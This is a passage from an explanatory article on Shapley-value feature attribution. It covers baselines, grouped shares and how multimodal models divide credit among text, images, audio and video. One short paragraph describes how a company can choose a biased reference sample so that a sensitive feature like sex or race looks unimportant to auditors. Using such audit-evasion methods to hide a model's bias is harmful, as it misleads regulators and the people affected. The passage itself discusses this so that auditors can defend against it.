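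Marginal removal has no such guarantee. If some combinations of values never occur in the data but can come up in independent draws, two models can agree on every real case and still have different marginal attributions. Even when every combination is possible, independent draws may produce some combinations far more often than the data do, and then there is no limit to how much the attributions can change relative to the change in predictions. Marginal attributions are sure to be similar only if the two models have similar outputs both on real cases and on artificial ones that combine features from different cases.

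One of their examples has three features. The first two are readings of the same hidden quantity with a little independent noise, and the third is unrelated to them. The outcome is the sum of all three, and the candidate models are

$$f_\alpha(x)=(1+\alpha)x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2+x_3$$

where α is between 0 and 1. The first two features are nearly equal, so every α gives nearly the same predictions. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the hidden quantity and third feature have variances of 1, the predictions for α = 0 and α = 1 typically differ by 0.014. The outcome itself has a standard deviation of about 2.2. The shares of movement are approximately as follows:

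| | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal, α = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Marginal removal, α = 1 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Conditional removal, any α | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If *x*₁ were a weather reading and *x*₂ an emission figure, retraining could make weather dominant without any noticeable change in the forecasts.

A more extreme example is a model that outputs ten times the difference between the two noisy readings. With the same noise, its output has a standard deviation of only 0.14, but the marginal attributions of *x*₁ and *x*₂ each have a standard deviation of about 10 and almost cancel when added. As the noise shrinks and the multiplier grows in the way Miroshnikov and colleagues specify, the output approaches zero while the attributions grow without limit.

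Conditional shares also have a drawback. They do not distinguish a model that uses *x*₂ from one that ignores it, so they are the same for α = 0 and α = 1. If the instrument that measures *x*₂ broke, the first model would make bad forecasts and the second would be unaffected. The marginal shares do differ between the two models, which is useful information for someone maintaining the instruments.

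### When grouping brings the two together

In the same example, putting *x*₁ and *x*₂ in one category solves the problem. Their combined marginal attribution is (1 + α)*x*₁ + (1 − α)*x*₂, which is almost exactly 2*x*₁ for every α. The category's share is therefore 67% for every model, and conditional removal gives the same share.

It is still important to add the attributions before taking absolute values. If α were 3, the marginal attributions would be 4*x*₁ and −2*x*₂. Adding them first would keep the category's share at 67%, but taking absolute values first would raise it to 6/7, or 86%.

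Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the categories are independent of one another, marginal and conditional removal give identical grouped values for any model, including one with interactions across categories. Grouped scoring removes whole categories, so the known features are never in the same category as the absent ones and, under independence, give no information about them. Drawing stand-ins "consistent with the known features" is then the same as drawing them without regard to those features. The marginal version also becomes stable, because it no longer uses unrealistic combinations.

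Summed shares also require that the model have no interactions across categories. In the paper's counterexample, category A contains *x*₁ and *x*₂, category B contains *x*₃, and the model's output is *x*₂ × *x*₃. The two features in A are correlated with each other but independent of *x*₃, and all three average zero. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and, in a particular case, every feature is 1, so the output is 1.

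| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped, either kind of removal | 50% | 50% |
| Summed, marginal removal | 50% | 50% |
| Summed, conditional removal | 35% | 65% |

Surprisingly, A's share in the last row is less than half, even though its unused feature gets credit of 0.15. Once *x*₁ and *x*₃ are known, *x*₂ adds little, so its credit falls from 0.50 to 0.20. A therefore loses 0.30 and gains 0.15, and the difference of 0.15 goes to B.

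An analyst who also wants feature scores can use Owen values. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that when the categories are independent, summing the Owen values within each category gives the grouped values under both kinds of removal. When the categories are weakly dependent, the results agree approximately.

### Correlation between categories remains

These results require the categories to be independent. Grouping correlated features together achieves this only if no correlation remains between categories, and in practice some often does. For example, cold weather increases heating, which increases emissions, so weather and emissions remain correlated however carefully the analyst assigns features to each category.

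When categories are correlated, grouped marginal removal still creates unrealistic inputs, though the problem is less severe than when features are removed individually. It combines a complete weather record from one day with complete emissions from another. The temperature and frost readings match each other, but a heatwave might be paired with the emissions of a January night. Two models that agree on all real days can disagree on that combination, so their grouped shares can differ. Conditional removal gives such models the same shares, but it still credits categories that a model doesn't use.

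The calculation with *x*₁ and *x*₂ also applies to categories. Suppose the weather readings are exact copies of *x*₁ and the emission figures are exact copies of *x*₂, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two sets. Correlation within each category does not distort the shares, because grouped scoring treats each set as a unit. But if the model uses only the weather readings, emissions still have a grouped share of 0% under marginal removal and about 40% under conditional removal.

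Correlations between individual features can also make categories look more independent than they are. Suppose weather and emissions each have an underlying level, and the two levels have a correlation of 0.9. Each category contains ten noisy readings of its level, with as much variance from noise as from the level. Any single weather reading has a correlation of only 0.45 with any single emission reading. Averaging ten readings removes most of the noise, and the averages have a correlation of 0.82. If the model outputs the average weather reading, the grouped conditional share of emissions is 0.82²/2, or about 33%. Using the correlation between single readings would give 10%.

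Ordinary correlation can miss dependence altogether. Miroshnikov and colleagues generated seven features in three independent sets. One set contained a number and noisy versions of its square, its sine and its half. Another contained the two coordinates of points around a noisy circle. Grouping by correlation paired the number with its half but left the other five features ungrouped. They recovered all three sets with the maximal information coefficient, a measure that is zero only when two features are independent.

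They propose using this measure to build categories that are as independent as possible. The choice between marginal and conditional removal then matters less. But if weather and emissions are strongly dependent, the method merges them into one category, and the two can no longer be compared.

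## How does the baseline change which category dominates?

Marginal and conditional removal both need stand-in values for absent features, and changing only the source of those values can change which category dominates. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, frames this choice of baseline as the question "Compared to what?" Attributions divide up the difference between a prediction and the baseline prediction, so changing the baseline changes the difference being divided.

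### The linear case

Take a linear model $f(x)=c+\sum_i w_i x_i$ and a single baseline input *b*. Replacing $b_i$ with $x_i$ changes the output by the same amount whatever values the other features have, so every order of adding features gives the same attribution:

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-b_i)$$

Crediting each feature with $w_i x_i$, its full term in the formula, is the special case in which the baseline is zero, as Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline*.

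Suppose *f* = 2*a* + *b*, and the case to explain has *a* = 3 and *b* = 10, so the output is 16.

| Baseline (*a*, *b*) | Baseline output | Credit for *a* | Credit for *b* | Share of *a* | Share of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 10 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| (1, 9) | 11 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 20% |

The model responds twice as strongly to *a* as to *b*. With the zero baseline, *b* still has the larger share because its value, 10, is far from 0.

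A zero baseline also makes shares depend on units. If *b* is a temperature in degrees Celsius, zero is the freezing point of water. Zero in Fahrenheit is about −18°C, so recording the same temperature in Fahrenheit raises *b*'s share from 62.5% to 82%. In kelvin it would be 98%. The baseline (1, 9) doesn't have this problem, because 9°C is the same temperature in any unit.

### What the common baselines compare a case with

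| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| Zeros or blanks | Why this output and not the output for an empty input? |
| The mean of each feature | Why does this case differ from one with average values throughout? |
| A sample of cases | Why this prediction and not the sample's average prediction? |
| A contrasting class | Why did the bank refuse this applicant and accept those? |
| A nearby counterfactual | What separates this case from a similar one with a different outcome? |

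Some analysts use a zero baseline without choosing it. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, note that Input×Gradient, a method that multiplies each feature's value by the model's sensitivity to it, has an implicit baseline of zero. If the analyst first standardises the data, a routine step that subtracts each feature's mean, the method compares each feature with its mean instead of its original zero.

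An average may not match any real case. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* (2020) interprets SHAP values as answers to "Why *f*(*x*) rather than E(*f*(*x*))?", where E(*f*(*x*)) is the average prediction, and warns that there may be no real case with that output. If a model scores half of all applicants 0 and the other half 1, the average is 0.5, which no applicant scored.

When the baseline is a sample of cases, the attribution (with marginal removal) equals the average of the attributions from comparing the case with each member of the sample, as Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game*. Positive and negative attributions can cancel in that average. For one hour in which their model predicted 210 bicycle rentals, temperature and humidity received 54 of the 60 units of credit. Weather would have a share of 90%, leaving 10% for hour of day, season and type of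 day. But hour of day had the largest absolute attribution in over 60% of the separate comparisons, raising the prediction relative to some reference hours and lowering it relative to others.

Merrick and Taly also tested a contrasting class. Their model of loan defaults gave a high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, which was too high for acceptance. The average score was 0.14 for all applications and 0.05 for accepted ones. Their rounded attributions give these shares:

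| Compared with | Recently opened accounts | Credit score, income and debt ratio | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 77% | 0% | 23% |
| Accepted applications | 50% | 32% | 18% |

The first comparison group consists mostly of other refused applicants, whose finances were apparently similar to this applicant's. Someone who wants to know what separates this applicant from successful ones needs the second comparison.

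A nearby counterfactual baseline narrows the comparison further, to similar people who got a different decision. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that these people are more relevant to the applicant because their position is easier to reach. In its example, a feature appears to protect against rejection when the baseline is the whole training set. That result would be a poor guide to what the applicant should improve if similar applicants who were accepted do better on that feature.

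Choosing reference cases close to the case being explained isn't enough. If they are scattered evenly around it, a linear model's attributions average out to zero for every feature. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) found that such a baseline gives nonzero values only for functions with strong curvature or a similar symmetry around the case. Category shares would then reflect the model's curvature and leave out its main slopes. Counterfactuals avoid this because they lie on the other side of the decision boundary.

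### Categories that hardly differ from the baseline

A category gets a small share if its values stay close to the baseline, however strongly the model responds to them. Suppose a model's pollution forecast rises by 5 units per degree of temperature and 1 unit per tonne of emissions. In a tropical town, the temperature is typically 0.4 degrees from its average and emissions are 6 tonnes from theirs. With the town's own averages as the baseline, temperature moves the forecast by 2 units and emissions by 6, so temperature's share is 25%. If the baseline comes from a town that is 10 degrees cooler but has the same average emissions, temperature moves the forecast by 50 units and its share is 89%.

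Merrick and Taly show the same effect with a model that recommends applicants to a removals firm only if they are men and good at lifting, so both conditions are equally necessary. In the data, 90% of applicants are men and half are good at lifting. For a man who lifts well, a baseline drawn from all applicants gives sex a credit of 0.05 and lifting 0.45, or shares of 10% and 90%. Sex gets the smaller share because most applicants in the baseline are already men, so setting sex to "male" rarely changes anything. If the baseline is instead a woman who is not good at lifting, each feature gets a share of 50%.

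An auditor looking for discrimination could easily misread that 10%. It correctly describes what separates this man from the typical applicant, but the auditor can learn very little from it about how the firm's model would treat a woman.

Giving rare values more weight can cause the opposite problem. Merrick and Taly explained a low score from a model that predicts whether an adult earns over $50,000 a year. Like more than 90% of the people in the data, the person had no capital gains. With a baseline drawn from the data, marital status and family relationship together had a share of about 78%, and capital gains had 17%. The researchers then drew each feature's value evenly from its possible range, so nearly all reference people had capital gains. The capital-gains share rose to 89%, and the family share fell to 4%. The second baseline compares this person's low score with the scores of people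 who have large capital gains, a comparison hardly anyone would choose.

Higgs and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos. The system's states form two lobes. When the baseline was the average state, between the lobes, importance was roughly symmetrical. When the researchers moved the baseline to the far edge of the left lobe, without changing the network or the attribution method, importance fell almost to zero near the new baseline and grew towards the right lobe. They conclude that a variable may look important merely because its value is far from the baseline.

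### Baselines from earlier years

A category with a trend over time gets a larger share when the baseline comes from the past. Suppose weather, which has no trend, raises a town's pollution forecast by 4 units on half of all days and lowers it by 4 on the rest. The contribution from emissions is always 2 units above or below its yearly average, which has been falling by 1 unit per year.

| Baseline | Weather | Emissions |
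|---|---|---|
| This year's average | 67% | 33% |
| Average from 4 years ago | 50% | 50% |
| Average from 10 years ago | 29% | 71% |
| Average from 20 years ago | 17% | 83% |

Weather dominates the differences between days this year, but emissions dominate the differences between today's air and the air of 20 years ago. Emissions account for all of the long-term change, because weather's effects average zero. Weather still gets a 17% share only because the usual calculation ignores whether each effect is positive or negative, so daily ups and downs add to the total instead of cancelling out.

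An earlier period is a natural baseline for explaining a change. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), which deals with changes in business measures, recommends the previous period for month-on-month and year-on-year comparisons. It suggests averaging over many reference points when a single one would be noisy or arbitrary. A single past day, for example, might have had unusual weather, and every later day would then appear to differ from it because of the weather.

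### One temperature map, four baselines

Mamalakis and colleagues tested how much the baseline matters in a climate problem. They used 80 simulations from one climate model, each covering 1850 to 2100. They trained a small neural network to take a map of one simulated year's temperatures, with 10,512 grid cells, and estimate that year's global average temperature across all 80 simulations. Averaging across simulations removes natural fluctuations such as El Niño, so the network had to pick out the lasting warming signal. They trained it on 70 simulations, and its average error on the other ten was 0.068°C.

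The researchers then explained one prediction, 15.4°C for the year 2022 in one simulation, against four baselines.

| Baseline | Network's output for it | Difference to explain | Where most of the credit went |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Mainly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
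| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

Many parts of the deep tropics received credit only with the zero baseline. The Himalayas mattered a great deal with the 1850–1880 baseline but not with the zero baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues published maps rather than category shares, but sorting the grid cells into "tropics" and "mid-latitudes" might well have produced a different dominant category for each baseline.

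The comparisons with the 19th century and with the end of the 21st highlighted much the same regions, with opposite signs. A region receives credit only if it differs from the baseline and the network responds to that difference. The high latitudes had warmed strongly since 1850–1880 but received almost no credit, because the network hardly relied on them. The researchers suspect that temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable sign of global warming.

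Two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline, so the baseline mattered far more than the method in this experiment. That may be partly because the network was small and its task close to linear, as the researchers say. They also explained only one map in detail.

A region with 30% of the credit accounts for 4.6°C when the baseline is zero, but less than 0.1°C when the baseline is 2025. Percentages alone would have hidden this difference, which is one of the clearest in the table. A share is much easier to interpret if the analyst also gives the size of the gap from the baseline.

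Mamalakis and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline to suit the scientific question, stating it explicitly, and using the same one when comparing methods. They think a single baseline without any information should suffice for classification, where the classes already define the alternatives. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) similarly places the baseline on the boundary between classes. The refused loan is a counterexample, because its two possible outcomes were fixed in advance and the share for the applicant's finances still rose from 0% to 32% when the baseline changed from all applications to accepted ones.

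### How much do rankings change in practice?

Drawing a new sample of reference cases may change the ranking, even if the type of baseline stays the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions five times, each time with 100 new random reference cases, a sample size that official SHAP tutorials often use. For a neural network on a dataset of 45,000 credit records with ten features, two runs disagreed about a prediction's most important feature 42.9% of the time. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs.

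Some of this variation may come from other random steps in the software, which the researchers could not fully control. The attributions themselves changed little, so the disagreement could come from features whose scores were nearly tied. Averaging over thousands of predictions would also remove much of the noise from a category share. The result therefore casts more doubt on explanations of single decisions than on shares for a whole model.

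Hwang and colleagues also tried the common shortcut of replacing the full data with a few cluster centres. Repeated runs agreed much better with one another, but on the credit data, 78% to 90% of comparisons with the full-data results exceeded the researchers' threshold for disagreement about the top three features. The cluster centres are a different baseline, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the results match those from the full data.

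Other tests found smaller effects. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) reports only small differences between zero and average baselines, and the average did better in the few cases where the gap was substantial. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) ranked agents by their influence on a topic from the social network Bluesky. Zero and average baselines gave the same top 100 in all five runs, while a baseline taken from the first day was more sensitive to daily fluctuations. Agreement between the tested baselines doesn't show that other baselines would give the same results. When zero is close to the average, as it is in standardised data, the two baselines are also nearly the same.

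Scoring features in groups may also make attributions less sensitive to the baseline. *GroupSegment-SHAP* found that grouped attributions were stable when the baseline sample changed and that KernelSHAP was the most sensitive method tested, but this evidence comes from one test case in each of four datasets.

### Selectively chosen reference samples

A company can also exploit this sensitivity by choosing a reference sample that makes a sensitive feature, such as sex or race, look much less important without changing the model. In experiments on real data, *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can reduce the feature's attribution by up to 90% and escape detection. Auditors therefore have good reason to draw the reference sample themselves instead of accepting the company's.

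### Is dependence on the baseline a fault?

Mamalakis and colleagues call this dependence on the baseline beneficial, because different baselines let scientists investigate different questions with one model. Merrick and Taly likewise want the person who needs the explanation to choose the reference cases deliberately. They draw on psychology research suggesting that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. On this view, "weather 67%" and "emissions 83%" don't contradict each other, because they are measured against different baselines.

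That argument is a good defence of a baseline chosen for a purpose, but a weaker defence of a software default. Mamalakis and colleagues observed in 2022 that geoscience papers typically did not discuss the baseline. A headline such as "weather dominates emissions" also leaves out the baseline used for the comparison.

Stating the baseline, as Mamalakis and colleagues and Sarpong and Commey both recommend, solves most of this problem, but it doesn't settle which baseline is right when several fit the same question. To explain why a January day was unusually polluted, a researcher could compare it with the yearly average, with other January days, or with all days that were not extreme. Ordinary winter cold would count toward the weather's share in a comparison with the yearly average, but not in one with other January days. If the same category dominates under every reasonable baseline, the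 researcher can say so. If not, the headline should include the comparison, as in "compared with 20 years ago, emissions dominate".

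## What do shares show about how multimodal AI models use text, images and sound?

The categories are usually obvious for an AI model that takes in text, images and sound together, because each kind of input, or modality, is a category. These multimodal models describe photographs, answer questions about videos and use lip movements to help transcribe speech. Many consist of a language model with an image or sound encoder attached, and researchers worry that they answer from the text and neglect the other inputs. In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) give the example of a model that answers "How many...?" questions with "two" because that was the most frequent answer in its training data.

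Researchers had usually tested how much a model uses each modality by removing or swapping one and measuring the loss of accuracy. Two such studies in 2021 reached opposite conclusions, one that models rely more on text and the other that they rely more on images. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the disagreement to the use of accuracy. If a model misreads a picture and answers wrongly, removing the picture can't lower its accuracy in that case, even though the picture determined the answer.

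The problem is worse when the task is to judge whether a caption matches a picture. If a model correctly rejects a caption about a cat when shown a photograph of a dog, it will probably also reject the caption when the photograph is missing. The photograph's measured importance would then be zero.

### The MM-SHAP ratio

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a share of movement instead. They compute a Shapley value for every text token (a word or part of a word) and every patch of the image, and define the text share as

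$$\text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_{j\in \text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in \text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{j\in \text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

This is a summed share with two categories. The researchers replace absent tokens with a mask symbol and absent patches with black pixels. They cut the image into more patches when the text is longer, to keep the numbers of text and image features similar, and this gave 16 patches for most samples. They treat a 50% share as balanced.

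They average the percentages over samples, and say that the additivity of Shapley values allows this. But additivity is lost once the analyst takes absolute values and ratios. The average is still a usable description, in which every sample counts equally.

They tested six models, including four versions of one called ALBEF, on 1,500 photographs with matching captions and with random ones. The text shares for three of the models were as follows:

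| | Matching caption | Random caption |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 35.5% | 62.8% |
| CLIP | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| ALBEF, tuned for image retrieval | 63.4% | 54.3% |

With matching captions, LXMERT relied mostly on the image and ALBEF mostly on the text, so Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that models do not all rely mainly on the same modality. The balance can also change within a model, since LXMERT had the highest text share of the three when the captions were random (second column).

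### Music and noisy speech

*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025) applied the ratio to two language models that accept audio. The models answered multiple-choice questions about music from the MuChoMusic benchmark. The researchers silenced short windows of the recording, with the window length set so that there were as many windows as text tokens. For a 10-second clip and 100 text tokens, for example, each window lasts about a tenth of a second.

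Qwen-Audio answered 44% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and had an audio share of 23%. MU-LLaMA was more balanced, with an audio share of 50%, but answered only 30% correctly. When Morais and Fuentes asked Qwen-Audio to describe the clips instead, its average audio share rose to 73%. (The paper prints this as "0.73%", but its other shares are fractions.) So the claim that Qwen-Audio relies mainly on text holds for the multiple-choice questions but not for the descriptions.

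A low audio share also didn't mean that the model ignored the sound. For one question whose right answer was a bell, the audio attributions for the word "bell" were small, but the positive ones were concentrated where the bell rings. The researchers saw the same pattern in the other questions about single sounds, but they found only 13 questions of this type.

Speech recognition offers a better test, because researchers can make one modality worse by a known amount. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, studied six models that transcribe speech from sound and lip movements. They matched the two modalities in time, so that removing one feature from either affected the same length of speech. In clean recordings from a collection of TED talks, audio had a share of 63% to 73% in most models. With background noise ten times as powerful as the speech, audio's share fell to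 between 38% and 46%. In one model, Auto-AVSR, it stayed at about 57% throughout.

For clean speech, the researchers also removed each modality completely. Without video, the models made almost as few errors as before. Without audio, most made ten to a hundred times as many. Given a video share of around 30%, one would expect removing the video to matter more. The share is probably this high because Shapley values average over many partial inputs, in which much of the sound is missing and lip movements help more than they do when all the sound is present.

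Cappellazzo and colleagues expected the models to depend almost entirely on video in severe noise, and they interpret the remaining audio share as a bias towards sound. That may be right, but the shares use absolute values, so noise that pushes a model towards the wrong word also raises the audio share. Removing the audio from the noisy recordings would help distinguish the two explanations, but the removal test covered only clean speech.

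### Six video models and two kinds of share

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, studied how models answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each video frame, word, number and punctuation mark as a feature, and sorted these features into video, question and answer-option categories. They then estimated Shapley values for the model's score on the correct answer. They replaced absent features with blank frames or blank spaces.

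The study covers six models and 50 or 60 questions sampled from each of four datasets. EgoSchema and HD-EPIC contain first-person videos, MVBench combines several older datasets, and LVBench uses videos about an hour long.

Pollard and Wray report two shares. Their "modality contribution" is the MM-SHAP ratio with three categories. Their "per-feature contribution" first divides each category's sum by its number of features. For video, with *n* features in each category, the formulas are

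$$\text{MC}_V=\frac{S_V}{S_V+S_Q+S_A}\qquad \text{PFC}_V=\frac{S_V/n_V}{S_V/n_V+S_Q/n_Q+S_A/n_A}$$

where *S* is the sum of a category's absolute Shapley values, and *V*, *Q* and *A* stand for video, question and answers. These are the results for video on EgoSchema, along with the accuracy of each model before and after the researchers blanked out the whole video:

| | Frames | Video share, total | Video share, per feature | Accuracy | Accuracy without video |
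|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 9% | 31% | 20% | 20% |
| InternVideo | 10 | 20% | 51% | 36% | 22% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 11% | 30% | 56% | 38% |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 15% | 16% | 72% | 46% |
| LongVA | 128 | 12% | 7% | 48% | 38% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 30% | 14% | 70% | 44% |

For InternVideo, video has the smallest share of the three categories by total contribution but the largest per feature. VideoLLaMA3's video share is the highest in the table by total contribution but falls by more than half when measured per feature.

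Pollard and Wray conclude that models under-use video. They find that frames generally count for less than words, and they describe video's total share as consistently low for every model except VideoLLaMA3, although InternVideo's is 34% on two of the four datasets. They treat a third each for the video, the question and the answers as balanced. But a third is a natural target only if all three should contribute equally, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

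When the researchers blanked out the answer options, LLaVA-Video's accuracy fell from 72% to 14% and VideoLLaMA3's from 70% to 22%. Random guessing gives 20%. A model that has to choose a letter from A to E can hardly do better than guessing without the text of the options, so some of the answer options' large share comes from the format of the test.

Blanking out the question had little effect. On EgoSchema, four models did slightly better without it and two did 6 points worse. With 50 questions, each difference was at most three answers, so the improvements are probably due to chance. The small losses support the researchers' view that a model can often pick the answer that fits the video without knowing the question.

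### Is dividing by the number of features a correction?

Pollard and Wray divide by the number of features because many tiny attributions can add up to a large sum. This happened in the earlier example, where summing gave a category of 100 independent features a 91% share, although the other category, with one feature, was equally influential. But dividing each category's sum by its number of features gives the large category 9%, which is just as far from the correct 50%. Dividing by the square root of the number of features would give the correct share in that example, but only because the features are independent.

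The result also depends on what the analyst counts as a feature. The study's two sets of shares imply that a typical EgoSchema question has about 30 words and punctuation marks, and its answers about 100. Suppose someone grouped VideoLLaMA3's 180 frames into ten clips and scored each clip as one feature. If the frames within each clip all shifted the model's output in the same direction, the video's total share would stay at 30%, but its per-feature share would rise from 14% to about 75%, with no change to the model or the video.

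A per-feature share is therefore better understood as a measure of how much an average frame moves the output compared with an average word. That might interest someone deciding how many frames to give a model, but it can't show whether the model neglects the video, because a model that spreads its use of the video across 180 similar frames will depend very little on each one.

Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, found a similar reversal with another method. They split the score of each word a model writes among the input positions from which the model draws information. In all nine models they tested, video contributed more in total than audio to words about sound events, but audio contributed more per position in eight of them. The researchers say the per-position figures do not measure a modality's importance.

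The division also affects another of Pollard and Wray's results. When they added wrong answers to the questions, the per-feature share of the answers fell, while the per-feature shares of the video and the question rose. Some of this is automatic, since extra answers mean more words to divide by. Masking gives mixed support for the idea that the models came to depend more on video. With ten extra answers, blanking out the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's score on EgoSchema by 40 points, up from 26. On LVBench, it lowered the score by 15 points, down from 20.

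Scoring each modality as one unit avoids the choice of feature size. With three modalities, exact Shapley values require only eight combinations of inputs.

### A separate term for joint effects

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, score whole modalities and also replace blank inputs with a nearby counterfactual. Their method uses generative models to make small edits to an image and its text until a classifier changes its prediction. The edited pair is the baseline. The method then restores the original image, the original text or both, and calculates

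$$\Phi_I=v(I)-v(\varnothing)\qquad \Phi_T=v(T)-v(\varnothing)$$
$$\Phi_{IT}=v(I,T)-v(I)-v(T)+v(\varnothing)$$

The last term is the joint effect of image and text. In the pollution example, this method would give 1 for wind, 0 for emissions and 2 for their joint effect. The Shapley values, 2 for wind and 1 for emissions, don't show that emissions have no effect alone. To get percentages, the researchers take the absolute values of the three terms and divide each by their sum.

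A test of the method used classifiers whose reliance on each type of input was already clear. Each input paired a picture of a digit with a text record containing an unrelated number. One classifier had learned to name the digit in the picture, and another had learned to name the number in the text.

| | Picture classifier: image / text / joint | Text classifier: image / text / joint |
|---|---|---|
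| MM-SHAP | 45% / 55% / – | 35% / 65% / – |
| KernelSHAP | 63% / 37% / – | 52% / 48% / – |
| InterSHAP | 91% / 2% / 7% | 2% / 92% / 6% |
| Counterfactual method | 88% / 5% / 7% | 5% / 89% / 7% |

Both classifiers are text-dominant by the MM-SHAP ratio, although one needs only the image. When the researchers also summed KernelSHAP values by modality, they found the opposite error, with the image ranked first for the text classifier. This is the most direct evidence that the modality with a modestly larger summed share can differ from the one a model uses.

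This is weaker evidence for counterfactuals, because InterSHAP, an older method that also has a separate joint term, does equally well without generating any. The main advantage of counterfactuals is that they show what to change. In one test, Hasić and colleagues trained a classifier on X-rays, 6% of which had a hospital marker that gave away the label "abnormal". The image's share was 19% for ordinary cases and 78% for cases with the marker, and the edits located the marker well. But generating the edits took 45 to 71 seconds per input, and the researchers had planted most of the clues that the method found.

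The method was also applied to a commercial model on 47 skin-disease cases. The text's share rose from 30% with the shortest descriptions to 53% with the longest, while the image's share fell from 42% to 16%. Since the text counts as one unit, the rise can't come simply from adding up more words. Longer descriptions probably contain more useful information, in which case relying on them is sensible. Joint effects of text and image accounted for 28% to 38%, which is too much to divide between the two without saying so.

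### When a modality has a negative value

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, tried to remove the advantage that text has when it simply contains more information. They chose 27 things, such as a barking dog, that people can recognise about equally well from a video, a sound or a written description. They then replaced one, two or all three of these with material about something else, and asked ten models factual questions about the original. The average accuracies on one half of the benchmark were as follows:

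| Modalities left intact | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 90.0% |
| Video and text | 89.3% |
| Audio and text | 83.9% |
| Video and audio | 70.5% |
| Text only | 79.6% |
| Video only | 68.7% |
| Audio only | 36.4% |
| None | 52.6% |

The researchers computed Shapley values with accuracy as the value function. Text had the largest value in all ten models. Audio had a negative value in seven, and the paper rightly leaves out percentages for those models, because parts of a total can't be read as shares when one of them is negative. In the other three models, text's share was between 44% and 64%.

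Al Nazi and colleagues describe audio as "actively detrimental" in most models, but the last row of the table gives a reason to doubt this. When nothing is intact, the correct response is nearly always to decline to answer, so the 52.6% in that row mostly measures how often models decline. When only audio is intact, the correct response is usually the fact itself. Audio's value therefore includes the difference between how well models decline to answer and how well they give the fact.

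For Gemini 2.0, accuracy is 81.8% with nothing intact and 10.2% with only audio intact. This difference accounts for almost all of audio's value of −0.24. Averaged over the ten models, audio's value is −0.04. If accuracy with nothing intact were 20%, the rate for guessing among five options, that average would be +0.07 and text's share would be about 54%.

Text has the highest value whatever starting accuracy is used, because changing the starting accuracy raises or lowers all three values equally. Replacing only the text also lowers accuracy far more than replacing only the video or only the audio. The researchers caution that their written descriptions may contain useful cues beyond the name of the thing described. Several of the models tested, including Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o-mini, have since been replaced by newer ones.

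Text does not always rank first among modalities. *Lluna* (2026) reports exact Shapley values for whole modalities across several tasks. Text ranked first on three datasets, audio on one, vision on another and clinical measurements on one about Alzheimer's disease. In another task, subtitles had a slightly negative average value, although they interacted positively with both sound and vision.

### Intervals around modality scores

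Published shares for a modality are usually averages, and individual samples can differ widely from them. In Parcalabescu and Frank's experiments, the text share had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points across samples. If a model averages 62% text and the variation is roughly bell-shaped, the image has the larger share in about one sample in six.

Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, calculate a range for each modality's score in each case. They train a separate model on every subset of modalities and measure a subset's worth by how much it reduces prediction error. They then compute Shapley values for cases kept out of training and use them to estimate a range that should contain a new case's score at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

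In a test with handwritten digits, each image was cut into nine patches, and each patch was treated as a modality. The central patch had the highest average score, but for some images the method selected a different patch as the most useful, which a single ranking for all images would not have shown.

They also tested which of three brain measurements help to predict memory and thinking in 557 people, some of them with Alzheimer's disease. Cortical thickness, measured from brain scans, was a significant predictor for women (p = 0.0002) but not for men (p = 1.00). These results need caution because the paper reports 36 tests across subgroups without mentioning any correction for multiple testing. The tests also treat the outputs of one fitted curve as independent observations, which can make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

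The intervals are for scores of predictive usefulness, which use a new model for every subset. They can't simply be attached to an MM-SHAP percentage, which describes how the output of one fixed model changes. But the same objection applies to MM-SHAP percentages, because a lead of a few points means little without some indication of how much it varies.

### What masking tests add

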